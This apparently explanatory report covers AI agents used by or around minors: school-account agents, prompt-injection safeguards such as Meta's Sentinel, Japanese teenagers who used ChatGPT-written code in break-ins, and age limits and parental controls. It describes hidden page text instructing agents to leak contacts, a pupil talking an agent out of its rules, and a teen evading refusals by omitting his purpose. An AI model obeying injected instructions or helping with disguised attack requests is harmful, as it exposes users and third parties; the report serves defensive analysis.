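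*What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) argues that security cannot depend on the model's judgment of what it reads. It proposes a system, INTACT, that records which script created or changed each part of a page, marks material from third parties, and checks whether each action follows from the user's request. That should make the classmate's trick much harder. It would probably help less with the console sale, because the girl did ask the agent to answer buyers. Not giving the agent access to the calendar would have been safer.

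### Drafts, recipient limits, labels and refusals

An agent that only drafts messages leaves the sending to the child. Like an approval prompt on her own phone, a draft guards against the agent's mistakes, including most leaks and injections, if she reads it. It is a weaker safeguard in Sam's case, because an angry boy may well press "send" 27 times. A button that sends all the drafts at once would remove the need to send each one separately. The draft-only rule also has to be built into the software that sends messages. If it is only an instruction to the model, a pupil may be able to persuade the agent to ignore it, as Mills did with Atlas.

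Limits on recipients work even when the child wants to do harm. With a limit of five people a day, Sam's story reaches five classmates before someone has to approve more. The software must count people rather than messages, or a post to a group of 27 will count as only one toward the limit. It also needs a single count for all subagents, for the same reason that a spending cap does.

A second limit could let the agent message only people the child has written to herself. Someone who writes to her first should not qualify, because otherwise any stranger could get onto the list by sending her a message. This rule would have stopped the agent from replying to the console's buyer. It would also have stopped it from approaching the three sellers of second-hand trainers, so a parent would have to approve new contacts one by one. Neither limit would prevent the agent from sending one cruel message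 to a classmate the child knows.

Labels tell the other side that an agent is acting. Blackboard wants agent companies to adopt HTTP Message Signatures, a proposed internet standard under which the agent's software adds a cryptographic signature to each request it sends. A platform can check the signature and show teachers which work came from an agent. An outsider cannot easily forge a signature, but a missing one doesn't show that the pupil did the work, because an agent that doesn't sign still looks like the pupil. IT之家 reported in August 2026 that the companies had ignored educators' requests for agents to identify themselves. Perplexity argued that identification would put students' privacy and security at risk. The privacy concern has some merit if a label reveals to a whole class that a pupil relies on an agent because of a disability. Showing the label only to the teacher would solve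 most of this problem.

If a personal message were labelled as written by an agent, Sam's classmates might doubt the details, but the story would still spread. A dishonest buyer would learn from the label that he was dealing with software he might be able to manipulate.

Finally, a school can try to keep agents out of its accounts. Joseph Brown, who directs the academic integrity program at Colorado State University, recommends using a lockdown browser, which blocks other software during a test, for every assessment in Canvas. It suits a supervised exam better than a week of homework, and a pupil can still read the questions aloud to a second device. Anthology, the company behind Blackboard, noted in an earlier post that real prevention requires control of the network or the device, which is more realistic for schools than for universities. A school that issues laptops can stop pupils from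 installing agents on them. But to stop an agent on a home computer from logging in with a pupil's password, the school would have to accept logins only from its own laptops, which would also prevent pupils from doing homework on the family computer.

### Why a school might let some agents in

A blanket refusal would also shut out pupils who do their own schoolwork but have good reasons to use an agent to operate course websites. A pupil who cannot use a mouse could tell an agent to open the assignment, read out the instructions and upload the essay she dictated. A pupil who struggles with organization could ask an agent to collect deadlines from six courses with different layouts.

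The alternatives can be worse for the same pupils. California Virtual Campus' *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) warns that returning to supervised in-person exams or handwriting would especially harm students with disabilities and those who depend on online learning. If a teacher hides a line of text in an assignment to catch agents, a blind pupil's screen reader may read it aloud as though it were part of the task.

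Companies have so far built more for other users than for school pupils. In August 2026, OpenAI's *New ways to learn and teach with ChatGPT Work and Codex* (2026) introduced agent plugins for schoolteachers, college educators and college students, but none for school pupils. A version for pupils could be allowed to read course pages and upload files that the pupil chooses, but not to open quizzes or post in discussions. It could also sign its requests, so that the teacher would know which agent had sent them. The pupil could still upload an essay that another AI had written, as anyone can without an agent, and the teacher would still have to ask her a few questions about it.

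## Japanese teenagers who used chatbots in computer break-ins

An agent that takes a quiz or writes to classmates uses the child's own accounts. In three recent cases, Japanese police arrested teenagers for getting into other people's accounts or a company's servers with programs that ChatGPT had helped them write or improve. In all three, ChatGPT acted as a chatbot, supplying code that the teenagers ran themselves, so anything the cases suggest about agents is an inference. Most public information about the cases comes from police statements to the press, which no court has publicly tested.

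### Phone lines ordered with bought passwords

In late February 2025, Tokyo police arrested three boys aged 14, 15 and 16 who lived in different parts of Japan. According to The Japan Times (2025), they logged in to the phone company Rakuten Mobile with other people's IDs and passwords and ordered extra phone lines. Police believe they obtained about 2,500 lines in roughly six months from December 2023 and sold them for ¥7.5 million in cryptocurrency (about $50,000, or $20 a line). The arrests covered 105 lines. The boys admitted the allegations and had spent the proceeds on online casinos and game consoles. One said he wanted to attract attention on social media with a sophisticated scheme.

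The boys had bought the passwords from someone they met on the messaging app Telegram, and police found about 3.3 billion pairs of IDs and passwords on their computers. The 16-year-old led the work on a program that logged in and ordered lines automatically.

Reports differ on how much ChatGPT contributed. AFP's *Japanese teens arrested for using ChatGPT to create illegal phone contracts* (2025), citing Japanese media, reports that the boys used ChatGPT to develop the program. *Online clandestine crimes spreading among Japanese children* (2025), a newspaper commentary republished by The Star, first describes the program as made with generative AI, but later says the boys created it and used ChatGPT to work more efficiently. If the later description is right, ChatGPT was helpful but not essential.

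### Seven million commands to an internet cafe chain

In December 2025, Tokyo police arrested a 17-year-old from Osaka over a cyberattack on the operator of Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafes. According to Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025), he and an unidentified accomplice sent fraudulent commands to the server behind the chain's app between 18 and 20 January 2025 and obtained about 7.25 million sets of member data. The company had to suspend some of the app's functions. The boy announced the attack in advance on social media and reported its success live. He admitted the charges and told investigators that finding vulnerabilities was fun.

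Kyodo News' *17-yr-old suspected of carrying out cyberattack with AI help in Japan* (2025) reports about 7.24 million commands, roughly one for each member's record. Even over three full days, that averages 28 commands a second. The boy had created the program with ChatGPT, and police believe he got its help by not mentioning cyberattacks directly in his prompts.

In July 2026, police also arrested an 18-year-old who was in high school at the time of the attack and denies part of the allegations. Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* reported that members of a group chat had shared the program, and that investigators think others may have taken part, including a boy then in sixth grade.

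### What the boys could already do

People have cited these cases as evidence that AI lets unskilled people carry out serious attacks. A blog post by a security vendor, Rankiteo's *Rakuten Mobile*, describes the Kaikatsu suspect as having "no technical background" and wanting money for Pokémon cards. But Jiji Press reported that he began programming in elementary school and had won an award in a cybersecurity competition. The Pokémon cards come from a separate allegation that he bought some with another person's credit card. The 18-year-old had also taught himself to program as a child and once came third in a cybersecurity competition.

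The chatbot's role is clearer in a third case. In July 2026, Tokyo police arrested a 15-year-old boy accused of cancelling 46,812 accounts on Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service, in less than four hours on 4 November 2025. Jiji Press' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* (2026) reported that he found the service's flaw himself by analyzing its data traffic. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *Teen accused of deleting 46,000 anime accounts*, he told police that the code he had written himself ran slowly, so he asked ChatGPT for help and finished it in a different programming language.

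ChatGPT therefore seems to have saved him time. That still made the attack worse, because a slower program would have cancelled fewer accounts before the company stopped him. His persistence also mattered. After the company blocked him, he changed his internet address about 30 times and carried on.

In the Rakuten case, the three boys could have ordered the phone lines by hand, since about 2,500 in six months is 14 a day. A program would have been far more useful for finding working passwords in a list of 3.3 billion, because trying them all at one a second would take more than a century. Criminals were automating that job long before ChatGPT existed.

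The claim is wrong about the Kaikatsu and Bandai suspects and unproven for the Rakuten boys, whose earlier training the reports don't describe. More likely examples of unskilled minors are the sixth-grader and another teenager who received the Rakuten boys' program and allegedly used it for a separate break-in. If either lacked the skill to write such a program, he relied on a friend who shared one. Chatbots may still have helped indirectly by making it quicker to produce a program worth sharing.

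### Companies that left the door open

Weak security arguably mattered more than AI. One of the Rakuten boys told investigators that they had chosen the company because its identity checks were lax. Existing customers could order more lines, up to 15 on one ID, without showing identity documents, so a stolen password was enough to order them.

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications had already reprimanded Rakuten Mobile on 22 November 2023 for breaking the law on identity checks, in the same month that the fraud began, according to the ministry's letter to the company. The letter attributes the fraud to a group of boys who obtained log-in details for at least 7,002 lines belonging to 4,609 customers. They could also have used those details to see whom the customers had called and messaged. The company knew of this leak by 27 February 2025 but didn't report it until 17 June,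 according to the ministry's *Administrative Guidance for Rakuten Mobile, Inc* (2025).

Ordinary unauthorized-access cases are similar. Miyagi Prefectural Police's leaflet *STOP⚠不正アクセスは他人事じゃない* (2025) gives national figures for 2024, when 72 suspects, 27.8% of the total, were aged 14 to 19. Seventeen were in junior high school. The usual method was to exploit carelessly chosen or managed passwords.

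An identity check on each new line would probably have stopped most of the Rakuten fraud, whatever software the boys used. A limit on how many records one user could request might have ended the Kaikatsu attack within minutes. But weak security is common, and companies have long relied on few people having the skill and time to exploit it. If AI enables more people to do so, the same weaknesses will do more damage.

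### From chatbots to agents

The best-documented break-ins with AI agents in 2026 don't involve anyone known to be a minor, though the ages of the two hackers described here aren't public. In June, *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a novice who breached 14 companies while the agents did the legwork, though he left "a few gaping holes in his work". In October, *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Reuters, 2026) reported on a Chinese-speaking hacker who broke into websites belonging to more than 100 companies while a security researcher watched.

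The June case supports the claim about unskilled attackers much better than the Japanese cases do. A chatbot's user has to run the code, understand the error and ask again, and many beginners give up at that stage. An agent writes the code and does all of this itself, so its user needs less patience. Most teenagers couldn't afford a few thousand dollars, but the Rakuten boys allegedly earned $50,000.

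Minors may already have done the same without the public knowing. Police arrested the first Kaikatsu suspect more than ten months after the attack and the Bandai suspect eight months after his own. At that pace, the arrest of a 15-year-old who used an agent in the summer of 2026 might not make the news until 2027.

### Refusing a request or reviewing the account

AI companies train their models to refuse requests for help with attacks, and often run separate software that screens messages. These safeguards work when the request reveals its purpose. The Kaikatsu suspect apparently got past them by leaving the purpose out, and he could have reworded any request that ChatGPT refused. A stricter rule would have to block questions that are harmless by themselves, such as how to make a slow program faster. Many teenagers ask such questions for homework, games or the kind of legal hacking competition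 in which two of the suspects did well.

The alternative is to review an account's requests over days or weeks. Suppose one in 10,000 young programmers is preparing a break-in, and these attackers are twice as likely as the others to ask a certain question. After one such question, the odds that the user is an attacker are still only about 1 to 5,000. Ten different questions of this kind multiply the original odds by 1,024 (2 to the power of 10), raising them to about 1 to 10.

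Even after that huge change, about ten innocent users would come under suspicion for every attacker. The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, but anyone building a program that fills in web forms will ask several of them, so the true odds that a suspected user is an attacker would be lower. A pattern like this justifies having a trained person read the conversations, which itself intrudes on privacy, but it doesn't justify closing the account automatically. A single detail such as a file full of strangers' passwords would be stronger evidence than all ten questions.

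Different companies also see different parts of an attack.

| What someone checks | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One request to a chatbot | A stated purpose, or code that names its target | Earlier requests, and a purpose the user leaves out |
| A chatbot account over time | Many small steps toward one program | What the program does on the user's computer; requests from other accounts |
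| An agent's actions over time | The sites it visits, the files it opens and the errors it meets | Much of what a separate program does after the agent starts it |
| Traffic at the company under attack | Millions of similar commands | Who is sending them, and whether AI helped |

The millions of small requests in the Kaikatsu case went to the cafe operator's server, so OpenAI would not have seen them. The police account suggests that the boy asked ChatGPT to create the program and then to modify it, so a review of his conversations might have found a pattern. In the Bandai case there may have been no pattern to find, because the boy could have got his faster program with a single request. If he pasted in his own code, that request might have revealed more than a month of conversations would, since the code was built to cancel accounts.

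If a teenager uses an agent instead of a chatbot, the company that runs it has a much better chance of noticing the break-in. It could see that the agent was logging in to one site as hundreds of different people, or looking for another way in after the site had blocked it. It could also limit how many accounts an agent may use on any one site, without having to guess the user's motives. Neither measure helps if the teenager runs the agent on his own computer with a model he has downloaded.

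OpenAI and Anthropic both publish reports on accounts they have closed for hacking, so they do look beyond single requests. The reports cover only attackers the companies caught, so readers can't tell from them how many were missed. Descriptions of the three Japanese cases don't mention a tip from OpenAI. Police found the Bandai suspect through communication records and came across the Kaikatsu suspect while investigating another group of minors.

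### After a minor is caught

The AI company's quickest response is to close the account. That interrupts the work, but a teenager can open another account or switch to a different company's model, and a parent can't learn the reason from the ban alone. Referring the case to the police is much more serious, and hard to justify if the only evidence is a suspicious series of coding questions.

In Japan, a suspect under 20 normally goes before a family court, and the *Juveniles Act* (Japanese Law Translation, 1948) makes rehabilitation the aim. The court can order probation, during which a probation officer or a volunteer supervises and guides the young person. Probation lasts in principle until age 20 or for two years, whichever is longer, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Procedure for protective measures*. The court can also send a young person to a residential facility or a juvenile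 training school, or pass serious cases to prosecutors. Children under 14, such as the one who was in sixth grade at the time of the Kaikatsu attack, are not criminally responsible, and child welfare authorities usually deal with them first.

The first Kaikatsu suspect's case was still before the juvenile court in July 2026, a year and a half after the attack. These hearings are closed, and no outcome for the three Rakuten boys appears to be public.

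Some countries also have diversion programs, which try to steer young offenders away from crime without relying only on punishment. Britain's Cyber Choices program takes referrals from parents, schools and police, explains the law, and points young people toward legal ways to use their skills. In the Dutch program Hack_Right, young first offenders do supervised assignments, often with a mentor from a security company, as part of a sentence or instead of one. Hack_Right's early evaluations covered too few people to show whether it reduces reoffending.

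Such programs fit the motives in these cases, since the suspects spoke of fun and attention more than money. However, two of the Kaikatsu suspects had already taken part in cybersecurity competitions, and that legal outlet evidently did not keep them out of trouble. An early warning may help more. In the first half of 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling young people that paying for attacks on websites was illegal. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found that such attacks stopped growing in Britain during the campaign but kept growing in the United States. An AI company could show a similar warning when an account's activity first looks worrying, and an innocent teenager who saw it by mistake would lose only a few seconds.

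## Meta Muse and OpenAI dots, agents closed to under-18s

Companies can also try to keep minors from using an agent at all. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, personal agents that can shop and pay for their users, are open only to adults. Each works for one person over weeks or months and can start tasks without being asked. Both companies have built careful checks on what their agents may do, but assume that the person using the account is its adult owner.

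### Agents that start work unasked

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. According to Meta (2026), people message it as they would another person, in its own app or in WhatsApp. It can open a browser, fill in forms, send emails and negotiate a price. It also remembers details that people mention only once and bases suggestions on them.

OpenAI announced dots three weeks later. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reported that each dot works in the cloud on its own computer and browser, and that plugins link it to over 4,000 apps. When nobody is using it, a dot looks through the connected apps for ways to help, using read-only tools. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, retells OpenAI's story of an early tester whose dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication. The dot prepared the invoice and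 sent it after he approved it.

This way of working makes an agent's actions depend less directly on what a child says. The girl who wanted second-hand trainers asked for them, but if a boy grumbles about piano practice while using his father's Muse, without asking for anything, Muse could suggest to his father a week later that he cancel the lessons.

Both agents run in the cloud, so taking away a child's phone doesn't stop a job she has started. A parent would have to pause the agent. Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026) notes that even then, scheduled tasks and jobs elsewhere in ChatGPT may keep running until someone stops them separately.

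### How Sentinel checks what Muse does

Each user's Muse agent runs in Meta's cloud on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that software keeps separate from others on the same hardware. The machine also holds the user's data and the passwords for any connected services. No other user's agent can reach it.

A second agent, Sentinel, runs separately from Muse on the same machine, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it. When Muse proposes an action, such as sending an email, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. Sentinel decides based on the permissions the user has given. She can let Muse read her email but not send any, or limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a certain period.

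The separation helps protect against prompt injection. Suppose a shop's page contains hidden text instructing any visiting agent to email the user's contacts to a stranger. Muse might follow the instruction and propose the email, but the proposal still has to pass Sentinel's check. Sentinel puts its questions to the user directly, so a hijacked Muse should not be able to answer for her. Muse can also use her passwords without seeing them, so it cannot reveal them.

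Meta executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving without reading. Muse therefore goes ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorized and asks about sensitive ones, such as emails and purchases. Users can look through a record of everything it has done and plans to do. The design is sensible, but its reliability is unknown because Meta's announcement gives no figures for how often Sentinel stops a harmful action or lets one through.

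### How dots ask for permission

OpenAI's arrangement is similar. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users give their dots goals, define what the dots may do on their own, and can write Custom Rules. A separate check takes place before a dot acts. The company's *Introducing dots* lists action review and approvals among the ways users stay in control.

A rule might let a dot move meetings by itself but require it to ask before writing to a client. Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet always need approval. Since 2 December, dots can also sign in to websites with passwords saved in ChatGPT's password manager or in 1Password (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). The user has to approve these sign-ins too. OpenAI is gradually introducing an Activity view that lists what the dot is doing, has done and is watching in the background.

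With both agents, one system proposes an action, another reviews it, and the account's user writes the rules and decides the sensitive cases. A child who can open the account can probably relax those rules as easily as her mother can, unless the company requires a password or face scan to change them.

### When the child answers the prompt

Suppose a 12-year-old boy wants to skip a swimming lesson. He opens Muse on the family tablet, where his father is logged in, and types, "Tell my school I'm ill today." Muse finds the school's address in the father's email and drafts a polite note. The father has allowed Muse to send email with approval, so Sentinel prompts for approval, and the boy taps "yes". The school receives a note from the father's real address, probably in a style close to his own.

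Sentinel worked as designed but, like a prompt at checkout, it could not tell who was holding the tablet.

Approval prompts offer even less protection when the child only wants to read. If the father has let Muse read his email, the boy can ask what he is getting for his birthday, or what the doctor wrote about his mother's test results. Most adults would not want a prompt every time their own agent opened their email, and a dot's background reading is harmless when the findings go to the person whose email it is. When a child uses the account, the findings go to the child instead, who can easily search for things the family has kept private.

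The checks still protect the boy against a dishonest website as well as they protect his father. Narrow permissions also help, no matter who is typing. If Muse may read email but not send it, the sick note stays a draft unless the boy finds the setting and changes it. The father would do better to lock the app with a fingerprint or face scan. Many phones and tablets allow this, though it fails if he has enrolled his son's finger on the tablet. He should also check whether Muse is available through WhatsApp on the same device, because locking the Muse app doesn't lock WhatsApp.

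The father could find the note afterwards in Muse's record of its actions, but he has little reason to look until the school mentions the illness.

### Minimum ages at five companies

Most large AI companies let teenagers use their chatbots but not agents that act across personal accounts. OpenAI's terms, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Terms of Use (ROW)*, require users to be at least 13, or older where national law requires it. Meta's general terms also set the minimum age at 13 and require users under 18 to have a parent's permission, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. But Meta's agent, Muse, is for people aged 18 and over, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy*.

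The dates in the last column matter because companies change these rules often, sometimes with little notice. The rules for Google, Anthropic and Microsoft are as of early 2026 and may have changed by December.

| Company | Chat | Agent features | How the company enforces the limit | Agent rule as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | 18 for dots | Stated birth date, age prediction, and a selfie or ID check for adults who dispute the prediction | December 2026 |
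| Meta | 13, with a parent's permission | 18 for Muse | Stated birth date on its social apps, plus software that looks for teenagers posing as adults; the Muse announcement describes no age check | September 2026 |
| Google | 13 on an account the user manages; younger with a parent's supervision | 18 for the browsing agent in Chrome | Birth date on the Google account, plus age estimation in some countries | Early 2026 |
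| Anthropic | 18 | 18 | Users confirm their age; software flags chats in which a user says she is younger, and Anthropic closes confirmed minors' accounts | Early 2026 |
| Microsoft | 13 in most countries | Unclear, because conditions differ between features | Birth date on the Microsoft account | Early 2026 |

Anthropic has the simplest rule, which is that minors may not use Claude. The other companies have to recognize a 15-year-old and then give her access to only part of the product. All of them start from a birth date that the user types in, and a child can enter a false one.

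The price of dots probably keeps out more children than the birth date does, since the free plan and the cheapest paid plan don't include them. This is a side effect of computing costs. When Ortiz asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, why dots were at first only for subscribers to the expensive Pro plan, he said that they needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help the company learn how people used them. Two months later, greater efficiency let OpenAI add them to the $20 plan. OpenAI has no timetable for offering them free, but if costs keep falling, the price will no longer keep children out. Muse has always had a free version, so price has never kept children from using it.

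### How OpenAI estimates a user's age

OpenAI uses more than the stated birth date to judge a person's age. Its *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the signals that the company's software uses: the general topics a person talks about, the times of day she uses ChatGPT, how she uses the account, and how long it has existed. Someone who asks about algebra homework at four every afternoon seems younger than someone who asks about mortgages at lunchtime. No single signal is conclusive, since adults such as teachers also ask about algebra.

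When the software classifies an account as under 18, it moves the account into ChatGPT for Teens, even if the user gave an adult birth date. This version limits content including graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay, and the promotion of extreme dieting. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* also describes reminders to take breaks and a study mode that gives hints. Teenagers can use this version on a paid plan, but a 16-year-old who pays $20 for a plan that includes a dot still cannot have one.

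OpenAI promised in *Building towards age prediction* to "take the safer route" and use the under-18 version when it was not confident of someone's age. An adult who is given that version by mistake can verify her age through Persona, an outside company. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. It deletes the images within seven days and sends OpenAI only a birth date or an estimated age.

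Age estimates from selfies can also be wrong. When NIST, the US standards agency, tested six age-estimation programs on visa application photos in 2024, the best was off by about three years on average. A program with that accuracy can distinguish most 12-year-olds from most 30-year-olds, but it can't reliably tell 17 from 18. Checking an ID is far more accurate, but many people would rather not upload one to use a chatbot.

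OpenAI concedes that age prediction "is not perfect", but its help page gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how often the system mistakes minors for adults or adults for minors.

If OpenAI wrongly decides that a teenager has turned 18, her protections turn off by default and the link to her parent's account ends, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. A linked parent may receive a notice beforehand, but only the teenager can verify her age, so the parent has to persuade her to do it. A 16-year-old who has just gained access to adult features has an incentive to put that conversation off.

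Age prediction also works badly on a shared account. If a girl does her homework on her mother's ChatGPT account, the software analyzes a mixture of both people's habits. It may correctly detect signs of a child and move the account into the teen version. If the mother then proves her age with a selfie, she gets her adult features back, but OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account, which was the system most likely to detect her daughter.

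### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose minors hold 10% of a company's 1,000,000 accounts, and its software correctly identifies 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults as minors. These figures are invented and don't reflect how well OpenAI's system performs.

There are 100,000 minors, so the software catches 90,000 and misses 10,000. It also flags 45,000 of the 900,000 adults. One third of the 135,000 flagged accounts therefore belong to adults. The share is this large because there are nine times as many adults as minors, so even a small error rate among adults produces many errors.

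The company could catch more minors by flagging accounts on weaker evidence. Suppose this raises the share of minors it catches to 98%, but also the share of adults it flags to 15%.

| | Original setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Minors correctly flagged | 90,000 | 98,000 |
| Minors missed | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Adults wrongly flagged | 45,000 | 135,000 |
| Adults as a share of all flagged accounts | 33% | 58% |

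The stricter setting finds 8,000 more minors but also bothers 90,000 more adults. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a minor can do if she goes undetected. She might get an explicit story from a chatbot, whereas an agent might give her a working email account, saved passwords and a way to pay.

This is a reason to treat chat and agents differently. A company could keep using age prediction for chat and require proof of age from anyone who switches on an agent. If 5% of the adults in the example wanted an agent, the company would need to check 45,000 of them, no more than the number its software already misjudges at the original setting. The 10,000 missed minors would keep their adult chatbots but would have to get past an ID check to have their own agent. Children who use a verified parent's account would still be able to use an agent.

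### Age signals from phones and app stores

A phone or app store can also give an app its user's age, so that each company doesn't have to work it out alone. Apple, for instance, lets apps request a user's age range, and parents can choose whether to share a child's. The app receives a range instead of a birth date, which reveals less about the child.

California will require such signals from 1 January 2027 under AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. As signed, the law requires the maker of an operating system to ask for the user's age or birth date when someone sets up an account on a device. The system must then tell apps which of four brackets the user is in: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. App developers must request this signal when a user downloads and opens an app, and the law then treats the developers as knowing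 the user's age range. Penalties are up to $2,500 per affected child for negligent violations and up to $7,500 for intentional ones.

The last point matters most for an adults-only agent. If a phone reports that its owner is 14 and she opens the Muse app, Meta can no longer claim it believed the birth year she typed. The phone's age signal is also harder for her to change than an answer on a sign-up form, provided a parent set up the phone and entered her true birth date. But nobody has to check that date, and a teenager who sets up her own phone can still enter a false one.

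The signal describes the main user of a device. On a family tablet a mother set up for herself, apps will receive "18 and over" even when her 10-year-old is using it. The law also shields companies from liability when someone other than the main user is using the device. It was designed for a child with her own phone, and it should work fairly well for her.

Websites are another gap, because AB 1043 covers apps. OpenAI recommends that new users set up their dot in a desktop browser, where the law provides no age signal. If a teenager has already opened the ChatGPT app, OpenAI will know her age bracket and must apply it on the website too. If she has only used the browser, OpenAI has to rely on the birth date and age prediction.

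### What a website learns when an agent visits

Other sites the agent visits get even less information about the user's age. An ordinary web request contains no age field, so a marketplace that wants to know a visitor's age has to ask for it in a form or require a document or a face scan. This is true whether a child or an agent is browsing.

An agent on a parent's account can answer the form wrongly without anyone lying. If the girl in the trainers example had used her mother's dot, it might well have entered the mother's birth date when the marketplace asked, since she is the person it works for. The marketplace would have registered an adult, and its records would look in order. A face scan is harder to get past by accident, because the agent can't complete it and would have to pass it back to whoever is holding the phone.

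HTTP Message Signatures, the standard that Blackboard wants agent companies to adopt for schoolwork, would let the marketplace confirm that a visitor is a dot, but not how old its user is. Because dots are meant for adults, the marketplace might even wrongly assume that a dot used by a minor is working for an adult.

Agent companies could add an age marker to the signed request. It would be safer to send the marker only to sites with an age limit, and to have it state only whether the company has confirmed that the user is an adult, because a marker that identified a child to every site she visits would help people who target children. Even the safer marker would wrongly identify a child using a parent's verified account as an adult.

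### Jolly and the plush dots

Critics argue that the products' marketing attracts children despite the age limits. Muse's mascot is Jolly, a fuzzy creature with rosy cheeks, and dots come with colorful characters that can wear berets and bow ties. On 30 September, the day after OpenAI's launch, the American child advocacy group Fairplay objected that both companies were using characters that appeal to children to promote products for adults. Fairplay's *Disney betrays kids with OpenAI deal, child advocacy group says* (2025) had made a similar complaint about OpenAI's video platform Sora, arguing that OpenAI claimed to prohibit children from using it while "luring" them with Disney characters.

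*A Clippy marketing moment with Muse* (Sataua, 2026), an article for Fortune, reports that OpenAI wanted a design that was approachable and would not get in the way of work. Names and distinct appearances help people tell several agents apart, and animation shows when one is working. Users don't have to choose a character. Meta did not answer the magazine's questions about Jolly.

OpenAI's reasons are plausible but don't fully explain the design. Someone who has four agents in one workspace does need to tell them apart, but four colored shapes without fur would be enough. Justin Joseph, who teaches public relations at Boston University, told Fortune that people may infer from a cute character that an agent is safe and trustworthy, and treat it "less like software and more like a companion". He was talking about consumers in general, but young children seem at least as likely to make that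 mistake.

Research on tobacco advertising gives some support to Fairplay's argument. In a 1991 study, Paul Fischer and colleagues asked children aged 3 to 6 to match logos with products. About 91% of the 6-year-olds matched Old Joe, the cartoon camel, with cigarettes, roughly as many as recognized Mickey Mouse. A mascot for an adult product can therefore reach children, but the study measured only recognition and did not show that the camel made any child smoke.

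Nobody has yet shown that Jolly leads minors to sign up for Muse. Meta launched Muse on 8 September and added Jolly later that month, so it could compare how many apparent minors tried to open accounts before and after the addition. The comparison would be rough, because other things changed over the same weeks, including the amount of news coverage, but it would be better evidence than either side has offered.

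### A ban or a supervised version

Excluding minors is a rule any parent can understand, and it spares the company from deciding which of 4,000 connected apps suit a 14-year-old. It also puts the burden of proof on the company, as many child advocates want. When OpenAI announced its teen version of ChatGPT, Fairplay (2025) replied that the product should not target minors at all "until it is proven safe for them". Fairplay's *Meta must stop harming kids with AI chatbots!* presents a letter in which the group and more than 80 other organizations asked Meta to stop offering chatbots to under-18s. Those arguments were about chatbots, but there is more reason for caution with agents because they can act.

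Some minors will use the agent anyway, just as many under-13s already use chatbots with a minimum age of 13. A teenager who gets a dot by passing as an adult loses the content limits, the link to a parent and the safety notifications that OpenAI sends to a linked parent about a serious concern. A child using a parent's account never had them. The ban leaves both without the protections that OpenAI built for people their age.

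A supervised version would give the teenager her own account, marked as a minor's and linked to a parent. Prompts for purchases and new contacts could go to the parent's phone. The agent would read only the teenager's email, so it would not have access to the family's secrets. However, more teenagers would use an agent if they were allowed to, and supervision would not make every one of them safe.

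In an invented example, 1,000 teenagers want a personal agent. Under a ban, 300 of them use an adult account and 700 go without. If one in 100 users of adult accounts runs into serious trouble, the ban results in three such cases. If a supervised version is offered instead, 900 teenagers use it, 50 go without, and 50 use an adult account to avoid their parents. Those 50 account for half a case on average. To do better than the ban, the supervised version must cause fewer than 2.5 cases among its 900 users, or fewer than one in 360, so it would have to be more than 3.6 times as safe as an adult account.

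If 800 of the 1,000 would get round the ban, the ban leaves eight cases, and the supervised version needs to be only 1.2 times as safe. The argument depends heavily on how many teenagers evade the ban, which the surveys of young people's AI use don't measure. The calculation also leaves out the benefits. One of the 700 who obey the ban may be a pupil who can't use a mouse and would have gained a good deal from an agent that could do it for them.

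For children under 13, a ban is better than supervised use. They have few errands that need an always-on agent, and their parents can do those. The case for supervision is much stronger at 16 or 17, when a ban is easiest to evade and the teenagers it excludes may be applying for jobs or managing a disability. A version for that age could start without payments and with a short list of contacts, then expand once tests show that the limits work. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction by letting teenagers use ChatGPT Work, its agent for long jobs across apps and files.

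## ChatGPT Work on teen accounts and the switches parents get

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026, according to its release notes, *ChatGPT Business catatan rilis*. Work can, for example, research a topic on several websites and put the results in a spreadsheet. OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains how parents can restrict Work on a teenager's account, which is the clearest evidence that 13- to 17-year-olds can use it. The page lists two switches for the agent's internet access, and both are on unless a parent turns them off.

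Parents could easily miss this, because OpenAI's launch announcement for the teen version, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), doesn't mention Work. Neither does OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, a table comparing the adult and teen versions on matters such as advertising, health data and search.

### What Work can do for a teenager

Work requires an eligible paid plan on the web and on phones, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, which gives no minimum age. A parent who has never paid for a teenager's plan has therefore probably kept Work off the teenager's phone unintentionally. The desktop app also offers Work if the plan includes it.

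The parental controls page shows that ChatGPT Work on a teenager's account can run code, create images and visit websites in a cloud browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers. It also mentions the teenager's directory of plugins, which can connect ChatGPT to a service such as Gmail or add instructions for a particular kind of task. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* says the directory is available on every plan, but access to a given plugin depends on factors such as plan and region. It gives no age rule and no list of plugins closed to minors, so a parent has to check the directory on the teenager's own account to see which plugins are available.

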